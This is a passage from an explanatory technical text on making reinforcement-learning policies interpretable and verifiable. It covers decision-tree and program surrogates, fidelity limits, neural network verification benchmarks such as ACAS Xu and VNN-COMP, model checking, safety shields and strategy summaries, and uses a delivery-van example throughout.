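1. Run a policy for several episodes and record the states. The network drives in the first round and the latest tree in every later one.
2. Label each state with the action the network would choose there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
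3. Weight each state by how costly a mistake there could be.
4. Draw a training set in which states appear in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in further tests. For the Atari game Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

The weight of a state $s$ is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ when the network chooses the actions, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward if it takes action $a$ first and then continues as usual. On an empty road, the best action might be worth 9 and the worst 8.8, which gives a weight of 0.2. With a cyclist just ahead, braking might be worth 8 and accelerating −92, which gives a weight of 100. The cyclist state then appears 500 times as often in the training set, so the fitting procedure uses the tree's limited nodes for states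 where a wrong action loses a lot of reward. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967.

### What the proofs cover

Every path through a decision tree is a short list of inequalities, such as "distance below 10 and speed above 30". A standard solver can combine these with equations for how the environment changes and search for a failure. The table shows Bastani and colleagues' results.

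| Task | Nodes | Tree's score | Network's score | What they verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | how far the inputs can change before the action does, at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | the tree never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | the pole stays up for ten time steps |
| HalfCheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | nothing |

The scores for the first three tasks are the highest possible. In cart-pole, a cart has to move while balancing a pole, and a single test is enough for a perfect score. The proof is weaker than readers might expect from that score, because it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

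The strongest result was for toy Pong, where a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball from falling past it and the ball's motion follows simple known equations. The tree had played 50 test games without a loss, but by the 3/n rule that only puts its failure rate below about 6%. The solver then found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The researchers added a node that chooses a safer action there, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses from any starting position they had specified. They couldn't prove this for Atari Pong because they had no equations for the game.

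Extraction can also copy a weakness of the network. In another version of cart-pole, the tree and the network both scored 200, but neither was stable. They kept the pole from falling but did not bring it to rest upright. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to imitate a controller from classical control theory instead of the network.

### Policies as short programs

A tree with 769 nodes is easy for software to check but hard for a person to read. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) aimed for policies short enough to print in a few lines. The policies drove a simulated racing car using 29 sensors. A person first writes a *sketch*, which fixes the form of the program and leaves blanks. Their sketch allowed if-then-else branches containing PID controllers, a standard engineering tool that corrects an error according to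 its present size, its recent total and how fast it is changing. A search then fills in the blanks so that the program's outputs stay close to those of a trained network.

One of the resulting programs controls the accelerator using only two of the sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise for 0.40. Verma and colleagues proved that the program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 between steps while the engine speed is nearly constant.

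The programs were slower than the networks, taking 62 and 159 seconds per lap on the two training tracks, compared with 54 and 110. But on four tracks that weren't used in training, the programs finished every time and the networks always crashed. The programs did well partly because the sketch built in a type of controller that engineers already knew worked well. Without the sketch, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete a lap.

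In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) extracted trees of 16 to 64 nodes without needing a sketch and converted them into Python code. The trees' tests can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so it needs a series of tests to approximate the same comparison. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games. They fell short in Tennis and couldn't control two simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

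Short programs are also easy to correct. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, the fault described earlier. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the height of the ball, without retraining the program. It still played the normal game as well as before, and it no longer got worse when the opponent stopped moving. In Seaquest, the player is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives points for killing enemies and none for each diver collected. One added line sends the submarine up once it has picked up a diver. This raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

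### Surrogates from Shapley values

A different method starts from explanations of single decisions. A *Shapley value* measures an input's contribution to an output as the change in the expected output when that input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose the van's average braking force is 0.2. Knowing only the distance to the cyclist raises the expected force to 0.6, knowing only the speed raises it to 0.3, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Distance adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Speed adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

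Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, calculated these values for many states and sorted the states into one cluster per action. They then picked out the states on the border between clusters and fitted a linear rule to them. For one cart-pole network, the surrogate pushes the cart left whenever

$$-0.5x-0.687\dot{x}-1.09\theta-\dot{\theta}-0.018>0$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their speeds. Surrogates for three cart-pole networks all reached the maximum score. In MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, two surrogates beat their networks and one did slightly worse. The tests covered only ten episodes, and the method worked only for tasks with two actions.

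In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) called this method SILVER and extended it to two Atari games, with 9 and 18 actions. They used a network to compress the game's images into 16 numbers, then labelled the border states with the action the original policy would take. In MsPacman, each surrogate was built from only 36 such states, and one of the trees slightly outscored the policy network it approximated.

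However, the first test in that tree is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, and nobody knows what feature 12 represents. A person can follow the tree from test to test without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. To explain the tree, somebody would have to explain the network that produces the features.

### Which policy is running?

In toy Pong, the original network did not lose from the starting position where the tree lost, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it lost from another. The proof about the repaired tree therefore gives no assurance about the network. Likewise, the edits in Pong and Seaquest corrected the programs but did not change the networks.

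If engineers deploy the tree, every proof and test of the tree applies to the van, but the network's test record no longer does. If they deploy the network and keep the tree as an explanation, the tree only describes the network, and either may have faults that the other lacks.

A simpler policy can choose the same actions as the original but use a different rule to choose them. Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's rule for fertilising maize in a simulation. They describe the rule as giving set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after seeding. The program chose the same amounts every time, but its tests compare soil nitrogen with the plants' total weight, the weight of their grain and the number of days, so it might depart from the expert's schedule if the maize grew unusually slowly. Its fidelity (how often it chooses the same action) was 100%, but its faithfulness (how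 well it matches the actual reasoning) was lower. This comparison was possible because the original rule was known, whereas a neural network has no such rule to compare against.

This mistake has also been made outside reinforcement learning. COMPAS is a proprietary formula that US courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a simpler model in which race was an important variable, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in ways that age and criminal history didn't explain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this faulty logic, because a variable can matter in an approximation without mattering in the original. They add that it is still unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

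### How disagreement adds up

A fidelity of 99% sounds high, but a policy makes many decisions. If a trip has 200 steps and disagreements occur independently, the chance that the tree and the network agree on all of them is

$$0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

To agree throughout 99% of trips, they would have to agree on 99.995% of steps.

Real disagreements are unlikely to be independent. They might all occur in fog, in which case most trips would have none and a few would have dozens. The average could be the same whether disagreements were independent or clustered in this way.

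When engineers measure fidelity, it also matters whether the network or the tree is driving. A wrong prediction by the tree doesn't affect the next state if the network drives, but if the tree drives, a single disagreement can take the van into states where nobody has compared the two. In the worst case, one wrong action loses all the remaining reward. If the tree has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps worth one point each, it makes about $\varepsilon T$ errors that can each lose up to $T$ points, so the total loss could be as high as $\varepsilon T^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=200$, this limit is 400 points, more than the 200 available, so 99% fidelity doesn't rule out losing all the reward. Bastani and colleagues proved that VIPER's weighting gives a limit that grows only in proportion to $T$, provided that the tree is accurate in the states where errors lose a lot of reward.

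They also constructed a task in which a policy with high fidelity performs far worse than one with low fidelity. The first differs from the network in a single state and receives no reward, while the second differs almost everywhere and receives nearly the maximum. Qian and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their Atari experiments, where a surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played MsPacman badly and one with only 54.7% fidelity played RoadRunner slightly better than its network.

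### Bounding the worst disagreement

For safety, the largest disagreement can be more useful than the average. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the *maximum deviation* between a model $f$ and a reference model $f_0$ that people already regard as safe:

$$\max_{x\in C} D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. $C$ is the *certification set*, which should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely.

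Between two decision trees, a computer can find the maximum exactly. Suppose a new tree brakes with force 0.9 when the cyclist is closer than 10 metres and 0.1 otherwise, and the reference tree brakes with force 0.8 below 12 metres and 0 otherwise. There are only three cases to compare:

| Distance to cyclist | New tree | Reference tree | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 m | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
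| 10 to 12 m | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 12 m or more | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The maximum deviation is 0.7, but if the van spends 1% of its time between 10 and 12 metres from a cyclist, the average deviation is only 0.106, which does not reveal the problem. Two trees with 100 final actions each require at most 10,000 comparisons. The exact method works only for trees that test one variable at a time, so it doesn't cover the two-variable tests of Kohler and colleagues.

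In one case study, Wei and colleagues compared a new model for approving mortgages with a reference tree. The largest deviations in favour of approval were all for applicants who had debts above 52% of income and had requested preapproval. The tree predicted a low chance of approval for these applicants, but the new model gave the preapproval request a lot of weight. An expert might prefer the tree's prediction. In another group of applicants, the new model's deviations from the tree looked like improvements, so the researchers treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of danger.

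They built the measure for supervised models, which make separate predictions, and suggest only in principle that it could compare two policies in the form of trees. It also doesn't yet connect a tree to the network it imitates. If $D$ behaves like an ordinary distance, then

$$\max D(\text{network},\text{reference})\le \max D(\text{network},\text{tree})+\max D(\text{tree},\text{reference})$$

A computer can calculate the last term, but Wei and colleagues knew of no extraction method that guarantees a limit on the middle one, and they left neural networks to future work. Engineers can search for inputs on which the tree and the network differ greatly. These inputs would make good test cases, but the true maximum difference may be larger than any the engineers find.

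Even a proven limit on how much a simpler policy differs from the original at each step would not rule out large differences in closed loop, because small differences can add up. If two steering policies never differ by more than 1 cm per step, but always differ in the same direction, the vans they steer can be 2 metres apart after 200 steps.

### Should the policy be interpretable from the start?

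Rudin and colleagues argue that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models wherever possible, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. An explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, so an explanation kept alongside it must sometimes be wrong. When the two disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong.

They also argue that readable models need not be less accurate. Many problems have a large number of different models with nearly the lowest possible error, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that some are simple. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, can require more than 130 variables but seems to be no more accurate than a tiny decision tree that uses a couple of them. Readable models are also easier to debug, which can make the finished system more accurate.

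This evidence comes mostly from classification, and it is strongest for tables in which each column means something by itself. Results for policies are mixed. Simple surrogates lost nothing in cart-pole and Pong, but the racing programs were slower and the small trees couldn't control Hopper. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that extracted trees perform poorly when a tree is a bad approximation of the network. The fitting methods may cause some of the loss. VIPER's fitting procedure chooses one test at a time and never revises a bad choice, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

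Training a decision tree directly can be harder than extracting one from a trained network. On cart-pole, a method that trained a tree directly had reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 episodes, while the tree extracted by VIPER scored 200. A network that nobody understands can therefore be useful for producing a tree, even if the network itself is never deployed. This is compatible with the advice to deploy only interpretable models.

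Another objection is that some trees are too large to read. At ten seconds per node, the HalfCheetah tree would take 27 hours to read. Kohler and colleagues don't consider such trees interpretable, because no person could work through the computation. Software can still check them. For each of five Pong states, Bastani and colleagues calculated in under three seconds how much the inputs could change without changing the 769-node tree's action. For a neural network with the same inputs, a verification tool of the time took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour.

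The hardest objection to answer is that nearly all the surrogates described here received sensor readings or a list of objects and their positions rather than images. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on raw data such as images and sound. For these data, they recommend networks with a readable structure, such as ones that compare parts of an image with known examples. Bastani and colleagues defend object lists by arguing that most safety proofs need a model of the world in those terms anyway.

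The van would need a detector to turn its camera images into such a list, and the detector would probably be a neural network. The list might leave out something important. In Seaquest, for example, a tree can't learn to surface for air if the list omits the oxygen level. The detector can also make mistakes. If it misses a cyclist, the tree will follow its rule for an empty road, even if the proof about the tree is flawless. The engineers would therefore still need evidence about a network they don't fully understand.

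## What can be proved about a policy that is not fully understood?

Engineers can prove properties of a policy without knowing what its neurons mean, but each guarantee covers only the property they specified. They can prove that the policy never makes a particular mistake within a region of inputs, or calculate how often episodes fail in a model of the environment. They can also add a shield to block actions that are too risky according to the model.

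### One property, every input

*Neural network verification* takes a network $f$, a region $X$ of inputs and a forbidden set $B$ of outputs, and asks whether

$$f(x)\notin B\quad\text{for every } x\in X$$

For the van, $X$ might contain every speed from 10 to 30 km/h combined with every distance to a cyclist from 2 to 8 metres, and $B$ might contain every output that scores "keep going" above "brake". The verifier returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time. A proof covers every input in $X$, whereas a million test drives could miss a bad input that lies between the tested ones.

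A network with two neurons shows how this works:

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

Suppose outputs above 1.5 are forbidden. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Each neuron receives a number between −1 and 1 and outputs one between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose to rule out a forbidden output because the method treats $x$ as if it could be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second at the same time.

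Splitting on the sign of $x$ solves the problem. If $x$ is positive, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so $f(x)=x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is negative, the first neuron is off and the second is on, so $f(x)=-x$, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

In a larger network, the verifier may have to split on many neurons. Every split doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided neurons could produce $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. The verifier can use ranges to find neurons that never switch. If $x$ lies between 0.2 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so no split is needed. Each neuron that the verifier can fix as on or off halves the possible number of cases, and one split often narrows the ranges enough to fix other neurons.

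Better bounds also save splits. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two lines gives

$$\frac{x+1}{2}+\frac{1-x}{2}=1$$

The $x$ cancels, so the bound equals the true maximum without any splitting. In most networks, a gap remains between the bound and the true maximum, so the best current tools combine linear bounds with splitting.

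### Aircraft collision avoidance

The field's best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 MB in total, to replace the table. These networks are policies, but they learned from the table rather than by trial and error.

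Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, ranging from "strong left" to "strong right" and including "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a fault between the tested points.

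Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced an algorithm that postpones splitting. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily disagree, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often fixed all the others. These are some of the results:

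| Situation and property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 11 hours |
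| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical gap: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | |
| Large vertical gap after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The last counterexample was a real fault, an input on which the network contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The property in the second row was wrong. Its 35 counterexamples turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

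The time needed depends heavily on the size of the region. For one input, Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that changing each number by up to 0.01 doesn't alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours. They did not prove that aircraft following the advice avoid each other, which would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

### What current verifiers can handle

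By 2026, these queries had become easy for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The table gives results for the competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 94% of the 3,373 queries in the main track.

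| Networks | Weights | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 80% |

For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples but proved no properties. Network size is a poor guide to a query's difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, while the α,β-CROWN team removed the easy queries from the transformer set it proposed.

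How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on. Then $2+\text{ReLU}(z-2)-\text{ReLU}(2-z)$ gives the same output, but both of its neurons can switch on or off. The Relusplitter benchmark similarly makes verification harder by replacing networks with equivalent ones in which fewer neurons are fixed on or off. The two best tools solved all 120 of its queries, but the third-placed tool solved 78%.

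Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such failure. On the vision transformers, a tool that finished tenth overall reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the winner reported 123. Those 200 proofs may be correct, but the benchmark would seldom expose a false one, because the α,β-CROWN team left out most queries with counterexamples when it assembled the set. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. This would also make it easier to trust tools such as the runner-up, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The runner-up gave no wrong answers in the main track.

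Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so an output very close to the forbidden set may fall inside it on one machine and outside it on another. A margin around the forbidden set gives some protection.

### From single decisions to whole trips

A proof about every single decision can still miss a van that swings wider with each correction. One way to cover the whole trip is to find a set $C$ of states with two properties:

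1. No state in $C$ is unsafe.
2. From every state in $C$, the policy's action leads to another state in $C$.

Then a trip that starts in $C$ never leaves it and is safe throughout. In the earlier steering example, the slow van's offset is multiplied by −0.5 at each step, so any offset within 10 cm leads to one within 5 cm, and the set "within 10 cm of the centre" passes. For the faster van the multiplier is −1.1, so an offset of 10 cm becomes 11 cm and the set fails.

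The safety certificates in the table above are networks trained to describe such sets for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier receives the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion as a single network and checks both properties over the whole range of states. It proved six of the 12 certificates valid and found counterexamples to the other six.

When outcomes depend on chance, engineers may want to know the probability of a failure. *Model checking can compute it if the environment is a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states and the probability of each next state after each action. Once the policy decides every action, the model becomes a *Markov chain*, in which only chance determines the next state. To build the chain, a program starts in the initial state, runs the policy to get its action, and adds every possible next state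 with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear.

The probability $p(s)$ of ever reaching a failure from state $s$ then satisfies

$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P\big(s'\mid s,\pi(s)\big)\,p(s')$$

with $p=1$ in failure states and $p=0$ where failure is impossible. Suppose the van brakes on an icy street. It stops with probability 0.9 and starts to slide with probability 0.1. At each step of the slide it stops with probability 0.4, keeps sliding with probability 0.5 and hits something with probability 0.1. The probability of a collision once it is sliding is $p=0.1+0.5p$, so $p=0.2$. From the start it is $0.1\times0.2=0.02$.

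The program uses only the network's actions, so the network's size and design hardly matter. The limit is the number of states. Ten quantities with ten possible values each can produce ten billion states, and nobody can list every image that a camera might record.

### Looking inside the network at verified states

*Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) uses model checking to choose the states for which to study a network's internals. Its main example is a taxi that carries passengers across a small grid without running out of fuel. The first passenger always has the same starting point and destination, while those of later passengers are chosen at random from four places.

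The researchers used the model checker Storm to prove that the policy was certain to complete two jobs. They collected the 12 states relevant to completing one job and the 206 relevant to completing two. For each set, they built a *co-activation graph*, in which each point is a neuron and the strength of the connection between two neurons is the correlation between their activations across the states. They grouped the neurons with the Louvain algorithm and ranked them with PageRank, which scores a neuron highly if its activity correlates with that of other high-scoring neurons.

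The groups for the two sets overlapped by about 97%, so mostly the same parts of the network seem to be active in both. The rankings differed more. For one job, the top neuron was in the first hidden layer, and the top inputs were the fuel level, one coordinate of the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. For two jobs, the top neuron was in the third hidden layer, and the top inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed.

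The researchers tested these rankings by cutting the connections from the top inputs and running the model checker again. The probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were guessing among the four destinations. When they cut the top inputs for one job, the probability of completing it fell to zero. The model checker computes these probabilities exactly for the trips in the model, whereas a sample of test episodes would only give estimates. The evidence would have been stronger if the researchers had also cut low-ranked inputs, since a policy might fail after losing almost any input.

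They also divided the 206 states by how much the choice of action mattered. In 22 of them, the network's scores for its best and worst actions differed by at least 100. The top neuron was in the fourth layer for these critical states and in the third for the rest, and the groups of neurons overlapped by 93%. In a second environment, where a cleaning robot must save energy and avoid collisions, the groups of neurons for two properties overlapped by 95%, and the ranking of inputs was the same for both.

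The graphs are weaker evidence than the model checking. With only 12 states, two unrelated neurons have a correlation beyond ±0.58 by chance about one time in 20, and a network has many thousands of pairs. The graphs therefore only suggest where to intervene. The model checking works only for policies without memory in small environments that somebody has modelled.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

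Understanding a mechanism can also reduce the computation a proof requires. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 very small transformers, not on agents. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest.

The network has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. This proves its exact accuracy but doesn't explain how it works. The researchers examined the weights and found that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to. They used this understanding, to varying degrees, to construct 102 ways of proving a lower bound on accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

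| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's separate paths one by one | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how it finds the largest number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one method for combining estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the network is right on the relevant ones, it must also be right on sequences that mix more numbers.

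The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points. If the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 3, the network is certain to answer correctly. If they could change it by 6, the proof must count the answer as wrong, even if the network always gets it right.

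This makes compact proofs unusually well suited to partial understanding. A wrong or incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee, but the guarantee is still true. Its tightness can therefore be used to measure how good the explanation is, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also recommends. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for networks that matched the simple explanation more closely, although in the clearest case the match accounted for only 41% of the variation.

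The main obstacle is that worst-case errors multiply. If each layer could at worst triple an error, a proof about ten layers would have to allow for an error 59,049 times as large, even if the errors usually cancel out. Even in the one-layer networks, when the researchers simplified several weight matrices separately, the combined worst case was so much larger than the real error that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. The guarantee is also an average, so a compact proof for a policy would need to cover hazardous states separately.

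### How a shield works

A shield avoids the problem of explaining the policy by restricting what it can do. Its designers need a Markov decision process, a safety property, a number of steps $h$ to look ahead, and the highest risk $\varepsilon$ they will accept. The risk of an action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\text{risk}(s',h-1)$$

where the risk of a state is the probability of a violation if the agent takes the safest available action at every step from then on. A computer starts with zero steps left, when the risk is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in all others, and works backwards. The shield then allows the actions whose risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

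Suppose the van approaches a stopped lorry and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. If the van keeps its speed, it will certainly get so close that even the best braking fails 10% of the time. That action has a risk of 0.1, so the shield blocks it. If the van brakes now, it stops in time with probability 0.95 and gets that close with probability 0.05. The risk of braking now is therefore $0.05\times0.1=0.005$, so the shield allows it.

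*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to sort states into four kinds. In a *safe* state, every action is allowed. In a *critical* state, such as the van's approach to the lorry, only some actions are allowed. In a *dangerous* state, every action is too risky, so the shield allows only the least risky one. In an *unsafe* state, the violation has already happened.

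A shield is usually a large table of states and allowed actions, which is almost as hard to read as a network. Rieder and colleagues explain it with three smaller trees. The first, a decision tree, sorts states into the four kinds, for instance by whether the distance to an obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres. The second gives the allowed actions for the states at one leaf of the first tree. If a user asks why the shield blocked an action, the third tree shows the most likely sequences by which that action would lead to a violation, adding them until their total probability exceeds $\varepsilon$.

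In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes and slips 5% of the time. The shield blocks a move north because the sequences in the third tree lead into a hole with a total probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075. The table gives the sizes for some other tests. In the highway tests, the car must stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and in the taxiing test, an aircraft must stay near the centre line.

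| Environment | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first tree | Average nodes in the second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

The first tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it doesn't have the fidelity problem of a surrogate policy. Its small size depends partly on users supplying helpful measurements, such as the distance to the nearest hole. The researchers measured the size of the trees but have not yet tested whether people understand them. The trees explain only the shield, not why the policy prefers one allowed action to another.

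Retraining the policy doesn't invalidate the shield, because the shield's calculation doesn't use the policy. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the shield limits the risk of each action, not of the whole trip. The calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible after taking an allowed risk, but the agent is free to take another. If the van took 20 independent risks of 5% on one trip, the chance of at least one violation would be $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$. The highway and taxiing tests avoid this by setting $\varepsilon$ to zero.

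### What the proofs take for granted

Model checking and shields are only as reliable as their model of the environment. In the example with the lorry, the shield allows braking because its table gives a risk of 0.005. Suppose that on a wet road the van gets too close 20% of the time instead of 5%, and the last-moment braking then fails 60% of the time instead of 10%. The true risk is $0.2\times0.6=0.12$, more than twice the limit, but the shield still allows the action.

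Small errors in a model can also add up. If the model misplaces at most a share $\delta$ of the probability at each step, the calculated chance of failure over $h$ steps can be wrong by as much as $h\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$ and $h=200$, the error can reach 20 percentage points, so a calculated failure rate of 0.1% guarantees only that the true rate is at most 20.1%. Like a decision tree, the shield depends on the detector that identifies the van's state.

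Verifying a single decision doesn't require a model of how the world changes, but it relies on the assumption that the chosen region contains the inputs the policy will meet. A proof that covers cyclists between 2 and 8 metres away doesn't apply to one at 9 metres. Compact proofs of accuracy rely on a similar assumption about how often each input occurs.

All of these methods also take the property as given. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of research from 2015 to 2020, describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's distinction between *intent*, which means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people want, and *correctness*, which means that the system behaves as specified. A proof can establish correctness but not intent. For example, a van that satisfies "never drive into anything" may still stop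 across a tram line, which people would not want.

Partial explanations can help here by suggesting properties that nobody had thought to check. Before researchers read the Pong agent's decision tree, there was little reason to ask whether its action depended on the opponent's paddle. Once they suspected it, they could state the desired property exactly:

$$\pi(s,y)=\pi(s,y')\quad\text{for all } s,\,y,\,y'$$

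Here $y$ and $y'$ are two heights of the opponent's paddle, and $s$ is everything else on the screen. A verifier can check this by comparing two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in the paddle's height. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove a related two-copy property only for small networks, partly because the second copy doubles the number of neurons. The format the competition introduced in 2026 lets engineers write such properties directly.

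## Do explanations help people judge which agent is safe?

An explanation of an agent's policy can prevent an accident only if somebody reads it and makes a better decision as a result. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain that researchers routinely leave people out of their evaluations, or ask them only how confident they feel or how well they think they understand. Measures of people's performance, such as how often they pick the better of two agents or find a planted fault, are more relevant to a deployment decision.

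In the studies that measured performance, well-chosen video clips often helped people compare agents. Most of these comparisons were about skill rather than safety, and the participants were mainly students and paid online workers. Their confidence was a poor predictor of their accuracy.

### Choosing which moments to show

Nobody deciding whether to use the van can watch every trip, and a random hour of footage might show little except empty roads. A *strategy summary* is a short collection of clips that shows an agent in selected situations. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, selected them by importance:

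$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is again the agent's estimate of its total future reward if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. For an agent that always takes the action it rates highest, this importance equals the weight VIPER gives to a state, so a state with a cyclist just ahead counts for far more than one with an empty road.

The program ran 50 simulated games and kept the five most important states, each in a clip of 40 consecutive states. The most important states can be nearly identical, so a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two.

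Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a slightly different rule. They call a state *critical* if acting at random there would be much worse than acting well:

$$\max_a Q(s,a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a)>t$$

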